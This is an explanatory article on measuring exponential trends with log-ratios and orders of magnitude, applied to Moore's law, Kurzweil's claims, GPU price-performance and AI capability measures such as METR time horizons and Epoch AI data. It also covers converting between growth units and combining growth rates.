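# How to measure the rate of progress on exponential trends in hardware costs and AI capabilities

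## Why the rate of an exponential trend is a ratio

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it changes by the same factor in every equal period of time. The number of components on a chip followed such a trend for many years after the first integrated circuits. Computing performance per dollar has roughly followed one too, as have some measures of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities. The rate of an exponential trend is that factor, or its logarithm. The yearly difference is not a good measure of the rate because it keeps changing while the trend stays the same.

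Two quantities both start at 100. The first gains 49 every year and reaches 149, 198 and 247. The second grows by 49% every year and reaches 149, 222 and 331. Their values are the same after one year, so they can't yet be distinguished. The first grows linearly, by adding a constant, so "49 a year" describes its growth completely. The second gains 49, then 73, then 109, so any figure for its yearly gain has to specify the year. The ratio of each value to the one before stays constant at 1.49.

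The general formula for an exponential trend is

x(t) = x0·e^(rt)

where x0 is the starting value, t is the time in years, e is the constant 2.718... and r is the log growth rate. At any moment the quantity changes at a speed of r·x(t), in proportion to its own size. Dividing that speed by x(t) leaves r, which no longer depends on the date. A positive r gives growth and a negative r gives decline.

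The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must rise to produce it. In base 10 the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The natural logarithm, written ln, uses e as its base. In any base, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so repeated multiplication becomes repeated addition. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

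ln x(t) = ln x0 + rt

which is a straight line of slope r. For growth of 49% a year, r is ln 1.49, or about 0.40.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Progress in OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two values, so a thousandfold gain is 3 OOMs and a doubling is about 0.30. A semi-log chart has an ordinary time axis and a vertical axis on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The gap from 1 to 10, for example, is as tall as the gap from 10 to 100. An exponential trend is a straight line on this chart, and the line's slope is the rate.

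### A fall from $1,000 to $1

Suppose a unit of computing costs $1,000, and its price falls smoothly to $100, then $10, then $1, with each step taking five years. Equivalently, the number of units that $1,000 buys rises from 1 to 10, then 100, then 1,000.

| Years | Price of a unit | Fall in the step | Units per $1,000 | Rise in the step | Change in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | | 1 | | |
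| 5 | $100 | $900 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | $10 | $90 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 15 | $1 | $9 | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |

The price falls by $999 in total, and 90% of that fall comes in the first step, which suggests a technology that made most of its progress early and then stalled. The number of units that $1,000 buys rises by 999 in total, but 90% of that rise comes in the last step, which suggests a technology that improved little for ten years and then improved rapidly. Both descriptions use the same prices on the same dates. The price completes half of its fall in dollars after a year and a half, while the number of units completes half of its rise after thirteen and a half years.

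On the logarithmic measure, each step is one order of magnitude, downward for the price and upward for the units. The halfway point is the same for both series, seven and a half years in, when the price is about $32, because the logarithm of 1/x is the logarithm of x with its sign changed. On a semi-log chart, one line slopes down and the other slopes up at the same angle.

A further step, to 10 cents, exposes another weakness of the linear measure. The budget now buys 10,000 units. The new step accounts for 90% of the whole rise, and the previous step, which had looked like the takeoff, for only 9%. When a quantity grows tenfold per step, the latest step always accounts for nearly all the linear progress so far.

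The dollar figures are still correct. A buyer who needs exactly one unit saves $900 by waiting through the first step and $9 by waiting through the third. But because the savings differ between steps, they don't give a constant that describes the trend.

### Why a logarithm and not a percentage

An ordinary percentage is already a ratio, and for small changes it works almost as well as the logarithm of a ratio. For large changes, a rise and the fall that reverses it have very different percentages. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) gives the example of two goods priced at 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second is 25% more expensive than the first, but the first is only 20% cheaper than the second. The mismatch is much larger for the changes seen in computing prices, where a tenfold fall is −90% and a tenfold rise is +900%. The natural logarithms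 of those two ratios are equal in size, at −2.303 and +2.303.

Percentages also do not add up over time. Two successive increases of 5% make an increase of 10.25%. Logarithms do add up, since the natural logarithm of 1.05 is 0.0488, and twice that is 0.0976, the natural logarithm of 1.1025. For trends, this second property matters at least as much as the first, because progress over two years should equal the first year's progress plus the second's.

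It is possible to repair the asymmetry alone. One can divide the difference between two values by their average, which treats rises and falls alike. Applied to the example above, this gives 1.64 for each tenfold step, but only 2.00 for the whole thousandfold fall, where three steps ought to make 4.91. Tornqvist and colleagues showed that no such repair can work except the logarithm. Their argument is short. A measure of relative change that does not depend on the unit (dollars or cents) can only be a function H of the ratio between the two values. Successive ratios p and q combine by multiplication, so a measure that adds up over time must satisfy

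H(pq) = H(p) + H(q)

and the only continuous functions that do so are multiples of the logarithm. Symmetry then follows without a separate assumption. If the measure must also agree with the ordinary percentage for very small changes, the multiple is 1 and the logarithm is the natural one. Orders of magnitude drop that last requirement and keep the rest, as decibels do for sound. The choice of base alters the size of the unit and nothing else.

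The log-ratio is older than its use in economics. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) traces it to a paper that McAlister published in 1879, and also constructs a family of measures between the absolute difference and the log-ratio. Of these measures, only the log-ratio gives equal progress in equal times on an exponential trend.

### What people measure, and what for

The older of the two families of data is hardware price-performance, the computing performance bought per dollar. It is usually measured in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) per dollar. Its inverse is the price of a fixed amount of performance, so the $1,000 example applies to it directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the resulting rate since 2023 in three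 forms: 1.49× a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. All three express the same slope, and simple arithmetic converts one into another.

AI capability is harder to measure because it has no natural unit like the dollar, so researchers must first build a scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a system is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A time horizon is a length of time with a true zero, so one horizon can meaningfully be called twice another. The zero and the unit of the ECI are arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores has no meaning. Tornqvist and colleagues restricted their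 argument to quantities with meaningful ratios, so it does not apply to the ECI. Epoch AI therefore states the ECI's rate of progress as a difference. On its dashboard, the frontier, meaning the best score reached by each date, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The figure for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year. These rates in points cannot be compared with rates in multiples.

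People want these rates mainly to predict when milestones will be reached. If the trend holds, the time to a milestone is the required gain in orders of magnitude divided by the rate in orders of magnitude per year. At 1.49× a year, a tenfold gain in chip performance per dollar takes a little under six years and a thousandfold gain about seventeen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil began measuring trends for a similar practical reason. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he had to design for the technology that would exist at launch.

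AI forecasters use rates in the same way. One interactive model by Epoch AI takes as an input the rate of progress in computer vision algorithms, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimate at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. At the central rate, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes five years. At the low end of the interval it takes about eight years, and at the high end about two and a half. The model also multiplies the rate by another uncertain factor, because other kinds of AI may progress faster or slower than vision, and it limits the total gain. Even so, the example shows roughly how much a forecast date can depend on one measured slope.

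### Moore's two doubling times

The practice of forecasting computing by extending a straight line on a semi-log chart owes most to Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but beyond some point too many of the finished circuits are defective. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per circuit minimizes the cost of each component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore wrote that it had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason to expect the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

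In the same paper, Moore also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. That is one order of magnitude in five years, whereas doubling the number of components every year increases it by one and a half orders of magnitude over the same period. The number of components and the cost of each therefore already had different slopes in 1965, although "Moore's law" later became a loose name for almost any steady improvement in computing.

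Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth in chip complexity among its causes. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Because these contributions are ratios, they multiply, and their logarithms add. The three come to 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 orders of magnitude out of a total of 4.8, so one can say that cleverness supplied about 42% of the progress. The raw factors can't be converted to shares in this way because they don't add up to the total growth.

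Moore thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the slope to change, perhaps to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches his own numbers, since without this third factor, growth of 640-fold in 16 years is a doubling about every 1.7 years. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of the forecast, gives another reason for the revision. Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips. If so, the slope changed partly because he was counting a different mix of chips.

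The revision makes a large difference over ten years. Doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024 in that time, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

### Kurzweil's two views of progress

Moore wrote only about chips, but Kurzweil turned the difference between adding and multiplying into a general criticism of forecasting, first in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and then in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of history, in which people project the current pace forward, with a "historical exponential" view. He argued that people easily make the linear mistake because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. One of his examples is the biochemists who in 1990 doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, having just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant pace the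 job would take 10,000 years, but if yearly output doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth. Kurzweil also warned against expecting more than even exponential growth could deliver, as he said investors did during the internet share bubble of 1997–2000.

The contrast is sound, but some of what Kurzweil built on it is less so. An exponential has no point after which growth turns explosive, though he wrote of such a "knee of the curve". The apparent bend depends on the range of the vertical axis and disappears on a semi-log chart. He also claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years, and counting each decade at its closing rate gives 20,460. Both totals are measured in a linear unit, a year of progress at today's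 rate, and the size of that unit depends on which year counts as today.

In *Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil, Bess objects that such reasoning soon yields absurdities. He calculates that within about 27 years a doubling would take roughly eight hours. He attributes this to applying exponential trends uncritically to historical events, though he accepts that Moore's law described chips well for a time. Every doubling takes the same time under an exponential trend, but his figures fit a series in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is faster than exponential growth.

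## Stating a rate and converting between units

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard states the chip trend in three forms because it lets readers choose the unit of growth. For training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the November 2026 version gives 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Other publications prefer percentages, the time to grow tenfold, or the gain over an arbitrary number of years. To compare rates given in different units, one has to convert them to the same unit.

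### The conversion formulas

Let g be the annual factor, the number by which the quantity is multiplied in a year. The other units follow from it:

- percent a year = 100 × (g − 1)
- log growth rate r = ln g
- OOMs a year = log10 g = r / 2.303
- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g = 0.693 / r
- tenfold time in years = 1 / log10 g = 2.303 / r

The reverse conversions are g = e^r, g = 10^(OOMs per year), and g = 2^(1/doubling time in years). If a quantity grows by a factor M in n years, then g is the nth root of M.

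Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of g = 1.49 a year, and the natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.399. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by 0.399 gives a doubling time of 1.74 years, and dividing 0.399 by ln 10 (2.303) gives 0.173 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The table lists these conversions for a range of growth rates, with examples from the dashboard.

| Annual factor | Percent a year | Log growth rate | OOMs a year | Doubling time | Tenfold time | Example |
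|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05× | 5% | 0.049 | 0.021 | 14.2 years | 47 years | |
| 1.10× | 10% | 0.095 | 0.041 | 7.3 years | 24 years | |
| 1.49× | 49% | 0.399 | 0.173 | 1.74 years | 5.8 years | AI chip performance per dollar |
| 2× | 100% | 0.693 | 0.301 | 1 year | 3.3 years | |
| 2.5× | 150% | 0.916 | 0.398 | 9.1 months | 2.5 years | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter |
| 3.5× | 250% | 1.253 | 0.544 | 6.6 months | 1.8 years | Cost of training |
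| 5× | 400% | 1.609 | 0.699 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years | Training compute of frontier language models |
| 10× | 900% | 2.303 | 1 | 3.6 months | 1 year | |

Percentage growth is the growth factor minus 1, because it leaves out the original amount. Growth of 5× a year is therefore 400% a year, and growth of 500% a year is 6×. "Five times more" can mean either 5× or 6×, so it is best avoided.

Rates over longer periods need a root and not a division. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, claimed that graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which most AI models run, improve 25-fold every five years. Dividing 25 by 5 suggests 5× a year, but that would compound to 3,125-fold in five years. The fifth root of 25 is 1.90. In a study of GPU prices, Epoch AI converted this claim into a doubling every 1.08 years, or 0.279 OOMs a year. The same study converted an estimate by the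 research group AI Impacts, that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors had grown tenfold every 7.7 years, into 0.130 OOMs a year. Huang's rate is thus a little over twice as fast, which is hard to see from "25× in five years" and "10× in 7.7 years". (The two rates are for different things, since Huang was talking about performance without regard to price.)

Small rounding differences compound when a trend is extended. The dashboard's 0.17 OOMs a year converts back to 1.48× a year, and its doubling time of 1.7 years to 1.50×. The difference is negligible over one year, but over ten years the first figure gives 50-fold growth and the second 59-fold, while 1.49× gives 54-fold. Headlines often round more coarsely. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes the training compute of notable models as doubling "roughly every six months" and gives the rate as 4.4× a year. Doubling every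 six months is 4× a year, while 4.4× a year is a doubling every 5.6 months. After ten years the two differ by a factor of 2.6. It is therefore safer to extend a trend from the least rounded figure and convert at the end.

Converting a growth rate to a doubling time swaps the ends of its uncertainty range, because faster growth means a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI reports a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year for growth in chip performance per dollar. The low end corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 years, and the high end to 1.4 years.

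Converting a growth rate to a doubling time can also skew its uncertainty range. In the GPU study, the raw performance of 91 GPUs in a low-precision number format grew by 0.103 OOMs a year, with a nearly symmetric 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.155. In doubling times, the central value is 2.91 years and the interval runs from 1.94 to 5.83, so the upper side is three times as wide as the lower. The doubling time goes to infinity as growth approaches zero, so its interval can become enormous when the data barely rule out zero growth, even if the interval for the growth rate has an ordinary width.

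### Where the rule of 70 fails

A common shortcut for the doubling time in years is to divide 70 by the annual percentage growth. At 2% this gives 35 years, which is correct. At 10% it gives 7.0 years instead of 7.3. At 49%, the rate for chips, it gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7. At 100% the quantity doubles in one year by definition, but the rule gives 0.7 years. For training compute, which grows 400% a year, the rule gives about two months, but the true figure is over five.

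The exact formula for doubling time divides 0.693 by ln(1 + p), where p is the growth written as a fraction. The rule of 70 replaces ln(1 + p) with p and rounds 0.693 up to 0.70. The replacement is accurate only when p is small. A bound in *On Absolute and Relative Change* implies that, for growth, the gap between p and ln(1 + p) is at most p². At 5% growth, the limit is 0.0025 and the gap is 0.0012. At 49%, the limit is 0.24 and the gap is 0.09, which is almost a quarter of ln(1 + p).

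Dividing 69.3 by 100 times the log growth rate gives the exact doubling time at any growth rate. For chips, that is 69.3 / 39.9, or 1.74 years.

The same confusion arises when people turn a yearly rate into a monthly one. If a trend grows fivefold a year, or 400%, dividing by 12 gives 33% a month, which compounds to about 32-fold in a year. The correct monthly factor is the twelfth root of 5, which is about 1.14, or growth of about 14% a month. Log growth rates and OOMs per year can be divided by 12.

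### Percentages of decline

If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year ago, a fixed amount of performance costs 1/1.49 of what it did, or 67%. Its cost has fallen by 33%, not by 49%. In general, when performance per dollar rises by a factor g, the percentage fall in cost is

100 × (1 − 1/g)

| Fall in cost | Cost remaining | Rise in performance per dollar | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
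| 33% | 67% | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| 50% | 50% | 2× | 0.30 |
| 80% | 20% | 5× | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10% | 10× | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 100× | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000× | 3 |

Percentage falls can't be added from year to year, because each fall applies to what remains of the cost. If a cost falls 33% a year for three years, 30% of it is left, so the total fall is 70%, not the 99% that adding would give.

A price that falls by more than 100% becomes negative. If a product literally became "400% cheaper", its new price would be minus three times the old one. People who write this usually mean that the price fell fivefold, or by 80%.

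Because of this ceiling, very different rates of progress can all appear as percentages just below 100%. For example, Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference (running a trained model) for a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. As percentages, these are falls of 88.9% and 99.9% a year, which look similar. In OOMs, they are 0.95 and 2.95 a year, so the second cost falls about three times as fast as the first. If the two costs started equal, they would differ by a factor of 100 after one year.

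Rounded percentages are also imprecise for fast declines, because large declines all have percentages close to 100%. A fall of "99%", rounded to the nearest whole percent, could be anything from 67-fold to 200-fold. For falls of more than about 90%, it is much better to report a factor or a number of OOMs.

### Three percentages for one change

A rise from 1 to 1.49 is a gain of 0.49, which is 49% of the starting value and 33% of the final value. The 33% is also the percentage fall in cost. The log growth rate is 40%, between the 33% and the 49%.

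This 40% is also a share of something. Tornqvist and colleagues, who showed that only the logarithm gives relative changes that add up, pointed out that it can be written as an ordinary relative change too:

ln(y/x) = (y − x) / L

Here L is the logarithmic mean of x and y, an average that lies between them. For 1 and 1.49 it is about 1.23, and 0.49 divided by 1.23 is 0.40. If the quantity grows exponentially, L is its average value over the year. The three percentages are therefore the same gain divided by the quantity's starting value, its average value, and its final value. Reversing the direction of change swaps the starting and final values but doesn't change the average, so the log difference is symmetric.

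Tornqvist and colleagues proposed the name "log percentage" for 100 × ln(y/x) and hoped it would replace the ordinary percentage, but it never did on any large scale. Their Finnish trade figures show the advantage of log percentages, which add when the underlying quantities multiply. From 1978 to 1979, the price of Finland's exports rose by 12.3% and their volume by 9.9%. The value of the exports, which is price times volume, rose by 23.4%, more than the 22.2% sum of the two increases. In log percentages, the price rose by 11.6, the volume by 9.4, and the value by their sum, 21.0.

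A gap of 1.2 percentage points is small, but changes in computing are so large that adding percentages gives badly wrong totals. If the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grow tenfold, each rises by 900%, but total computing power rises by 9,900%, not the 1,800% that adding would give. In log percentages, each rises by about 230 and the total by about 461, which is their sum apart from rounding.

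Log percentages can confuse general readers. A tenfold fall in cost is a change of −230 log percent, which looks impossible to anyone who knows that a cost can't fall by more than 100 percent. Orders of magnitude add up in the same way and avoid this confusion, so they are usually the better choice for computing trends.

### Combining rates

Export value is price times volume, and many quantities in computing are products of the same kind. When one quantity is the product of two others, their annual factors multiply. Their log growth rates and their OOMs a year add. Doubling times do neither, but their reciprocals add, because one over a doubling time is the number of doublings per year:

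1/T = 1/T1 + 1/T2

Dividing two quantities' growth factors, or subtracting their growth rates in OOMs, gives the growth of their quotient. Across the 470 GPUs in the GPU study, performance grew by 0.130 OOMs a year and performance per dollar by 0.122. Price is performance divided by performance per dollar, so the price of a GPU must have grown by the difference, 0.008 OOMs a year, or about 2% a year.

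Training compute is roughly the amount of money spent on training times the computation that each dollar buys. The dashboard's rates for the cost of training and for chip performance per dollar can therefore be combined:

| | Cost of training | Performance per dollar | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual factor | 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× | multiply |
| OOMs a year | 0.544 | 0.173 | 0.717 | add |
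| Doublings a year | 1.81 | 0.58 | 2.38 | add |
| Doubling time | 6.6 months | 20.9 months | 5.0 months | add the reciprocals |

The result, 5.2× a year, is close to the 5× that Epoch AI reports for training compute directly. Spending accounts for 0.544 of the 0.717 OOMs, or about three quarters of the growth, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute over the longer trend since 2010 to increased spending, and some to better hardware.

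The match is rough, though, and partly luck. The chip figure covers purchases from 2023 to 2025, while the compute figure covers the years since 2020. The chip figure is also an average over all purchases, and a company may train its largest models on a different mix of chips, some of them several years old. Training costs normally also include expenses such as staff and electricity, whose prices follow separate trends.

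Inflation is another possible mismatch. The 49% is in constant 2025 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI puts the growth at 45% a year. If the training costs are also unadjusted, the right product is 3.5 × 1.45, or 5.1×.

The units do not quite cancel either. Dollars times operations per dollar gives operations, but chip price-performance is measured in operations *per second* per dollar. Converting between them requires assuming that each chip runs for the same number of seconds over its life and at the same fraction of its theoretical speed. That fraction may be rising. In a separate analysis of training compute, Epoch AI used data from only 22 models to estimate that it grew 1.1× a year, with an interval from 1.0× to 1.2×. Including this growth would raise the product from 5.2× to 5.7×.

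The 5× figure is also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. If costs grow 3.5× a year, any growth in performance per dollar between 1.14× and 1.71× a year would give a result within that interval. The calculation is a useful check that none of the three figures is wildly wrong, but it can't confirm the 1.49×.

The separate analysis of training compute instead split the growth into the speed of each chip (1.41× a year), the number of chips (1.69×) and the length of training (1.53×). These multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured for training compute, because data are missing for some models. Some have a known training time but an unknown number of chips, or the reverse, so each of the three trends is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three quantities for each model that had all of them and fitted a trend to the products,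 it got 4.27×. In logarithms, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer training for about a third, and faster chips for about a quarter.

All of this applies to products of exponential trends, but not to their sums. The sum of two exponential trends is exponential only if they grow at the same rate. Suppose two companies own equal amounts of computing power, and one doubles its stock every year while the other multiplies it by five. Their combined stock grows 3.5× in the first year and 4.1× in the second, and its growth approaches 5× a year as the faster company's share of the total rises.

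### Averaging rates over several years

Growth is rarely the same every year, so people often want a single average. The dashboard shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing roughly 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year since 2024. If it grew 6× in the first year and 2.5× in each of the next two, the total would be 37.5× over three years. The right average is the geometric mean of the three factors, which is the cube root of 37.5, or about 3.35×, because growing at that rate every year gives the same total.

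The ordinary mean of 6, 2.5 and 2.5 is 3.67×. Three years at that rate would give 49-fold growth, about a third too much. Averaging the doubling times gives too little growth. They are 4.6, 9.1 and 9.1 months, and their mean of 7.6 months gives only 27-fold growth in three years. OOMs can be averaged in the usual way because they add up over time. The mean of 0.778, 0.398 and 0.398 is 0.525 OOMs a year, which is 3.35× again.

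The ordinary mean of yearly growth factors is never lower than their geometric mean, and the gap widens as growth varies more from year to year. If a quantity rises tenfold one year and falls to a tenth of that the next, it ends where it began. The ordinary mean of its factors, 10 and 0.1, is 5.05, which would mean growth of 5.05× a year. The geometric mean is 1, which correctly indicates no growth.

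Chip performance per dollar had a milder version of this problem. Chips bought in 2024 gave on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. The ordinary mean of the two gains is 57%, but the geometric mean of 1.23 and 1.91 is 1.53, so the average growth was 53% a year. Epoch AI got 49% because it fitted a line through twelve quarters instead of comparing yearly averages.

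### Comparing two rates

Training compute grows 5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Dividing their log growth rates, 1.609 by 0.399, shows that compute grows 4.0 times as fast, so it covers any given number of orders of magnitude in a quarter of the time. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, the factor by which the ratio of compute to performance per dollar grows each year. Dividing the percentage increases, 400 by 49, gives 8.2, which has no useful meaning here.

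METR's revision of its time-horizon estimates makes the choice of measure more awkward. In January 2026 the organisation replaced its set of 170 test tasks with a larger set of 228. For models released since 2023, the doubling time that it estimates from a fitted trend went from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days with the new ones. METR described this as progress being "20% more rapid". The same revision looks like this in other units:

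| | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Tenfold time | 549 days | 435 days | −21% |
| Log growth rate | 1.53 a year | 1.94 a year | +26% |
| OOMs a year | 0.67 | 0.84 | +26% |
| Annual factor | 4.6× | 6.9× | +50% |

The line became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. Both estimates cover largely the same models, so these changes don't mean that AI progress sped up.

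The 21% fall is the relevant figure for someone waiting for a particular milestone, because the wait becomes 21% shorter whatever gain is required. For instance, a hundredfold increase in the time horizon would take about 2.4 years instead of 3.0.

Progress is 26% faster, meaning that any fixed period contains 26% more doublings, or orders of magnitude. This figure differs from the reduction in doubling time for the same reason that a car which covers a route in 21% less time has driven 26% faster. METR's "20%" is the reduction in doubling time, but "more rapid" describes speed, so 26% would have been the better number.

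The 50% figure measures only how much longer the predicted time horizon is after exactly one year. From a starting horizon of one hour, the old rate gives 4.6 hours after a year and the new rate gives 6.9. The new prediction is only about 3% higher after one month, but 124% higher after two years (48 hours compared with 21). The figure depends on the length of the forecast as much as on the two trends, so it should always come with a date.

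Comparing annual factors can even reverse which of two revisions looks larger. For models released since 2024, METR's new tasks shortened the doubling time from 109 to 89 days. The doubling time fell by 19% and the log growth rate rose by 23%, both slightly smaller changes than for models released since 2023. Yet the annual factor rose by 70%, from 10.2× to 17.4×, because the trend was already faster and the same proportional change in speed compounds over more doublings in a year.

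## Measuring the fall in hardware costs

Published estimates of how fast computing hardware's performance per dollar has grown range from tenfold in about four years to tenfold in about seventeen. Some of that spread reflects real changes in the pace of progress, but much of it comes from differences in definitions. Every series divides a speed by a price, and whoever builds one must decide how to measure the speed, which price to use, and which of the chips on sale at each date to include.

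### A rate from two chips

The shortest possible series has two points. Nvidia released the P100, a GPU for data centres, in April 2016, and the Blackwell Ultra in August 2025, 9.4 years later. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, the product built around the newer chip, costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in 2025 dollars. For arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI's hardware data give the P100 a speed of 19 trillion operations per second and the Blackwell Ultra 2,500 trillion. The rate follows in four steps:

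- gain in speed: 2,500 / 19 = 132×
- gain in speed per dollar: 132 / 5.5 = 24×
- the same gain in OOMs: log10 24 = 1.38
- OOMs a year: 1.38 / 9.4 = 0.147

That is a factor of 1.40 per year, or tenfold every 6.8 years. The next table compares the same two chips at the same prices, changing only the measure of speed.

| Measure of speed | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | OOMs a year | Annual factor | Tenfold time |
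|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 8.6× | 1.6× | 0.021 | 1.05× | 48 years |
| 32-bit in 2016, TF32 in 2025 | 129× | 23× | 0.146 | 1.40× | 6.9 years |
| 16-bit | 132× | 24× | 0.147 | 1.40× | 6.8 years |
| Bit-operations | about 200× | about 37× | 0.167 | 1.47× | 6.0 years |

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but the circuit for each operation takes up less space, so more circuits fit on the chip. The 32-bit format (FP32, or single precision) was long the standard for graphics, while 16 bits (FP16, or half precision) are usually enough for training a neural network. Since 2017, Nvidia has also included tensor cores, which are units that multiply small matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Tensor cores can use TF32, a 19-bit format, for work that programmers would once have done in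 32 bits. Comparing only the ordinary 32-bit cores shows almost no progress in nine years, because Nvidia focused on tensor cores and shorter formats instead.

The last row uses the measure behind Epoch AI's figure of 1.49× a year. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a move from 16 bits to 8 counts as progress only if the speed more than doubles. The 200× gain on this measure is larger than the 132× gain at 16 bits, so the score of at least one of the two chips must come from another format.

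Changing the measure of price instead has a smaller effect here. Buyers also pay for servers, networking and electricity. Suppose these cost as much as the chip itself over the P100's life, and have since doubled while the chip's price rose 5.5-fold. The total cost then rises from 2 to 7.5 times the P100's price, a 3.75-fold increase. Speed per dollar at 16 bits grows 35-fold, or 1.46× a year instead of 1.40×, and the time for a tenfold gain falls to 6.1 years. If the other costs had grown faster than the chip's price, growth would have been slower than 1.40× a year.

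### Choosing a measure of speed

Most series use theoretical peak speed, the number of operations a chip could perform if every unit were busy in every cycle. Manufacturers publish this figure for nearly all chips, but real programs run slower. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) guesses that actual speed falls short of the peak by a roughly constant factor. If so, using peak speed doesn't distort the measured rate, because a constant factor moves the line on a semi-log chart up or down without changing its slope.

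The factor may well not be constant. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak speed, depending on the size of the model and how engineers divide it among chips. Going from 20% to 70% would be a gain of 0.54 OOMs. Spread over 50 years, that gain would hardly affect the measured rate, but over five years it would add 0.11 OOMs a year, almost as much as the whole rate in many GPU series. The share of peak speed achieved could also fall. The same study found that the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory doubled about every four years, while peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, so programs that depend on memory may be able to use a shrinking share of the peak.

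The alternative is a benchmark, a standard program that testers run on every machine. This measures actual speed, but only on that program. Benchmarks also change. AI Impacts twice found that what was supposedly the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different times, and two versions of another, Geekbench, differed by a factor of five. Even with stable tests, the choice of measure affects the slope. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) reports that the philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom measured the same collection of computers in two ways in 2008. Performance per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), but every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations with the LINPACK benchmark.

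For GPUs, the number format usually matters more than the choice between peak and benchmark performance. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that, for the cheapest GPUs on the market, the price per FLOPS falls tenfold in about 17 years for single precision, 10 for half precision, and 5 for half-precision fused multiply-adds, the combined multiplications and additions that tensor cores perform. AI Impacts suspected that the faster rates were partly a "catching up" effect, as designers gave half-precision arithmetic more of the chip. Gains from reallocating chip space end once the reallocation is complete.

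In Epoch AI's 2023 study, chips performed 16-bit tensor operations about eight times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit operations. Eight is three doublings, so at the usual 2.3 years per doubling, the gain from switching format once equals about seven years of ordinary progress. In its 2017 data, however, AI Impacts found that 64-bit performance per dollar had got worse over five years, and guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing it for 32-bit speed.

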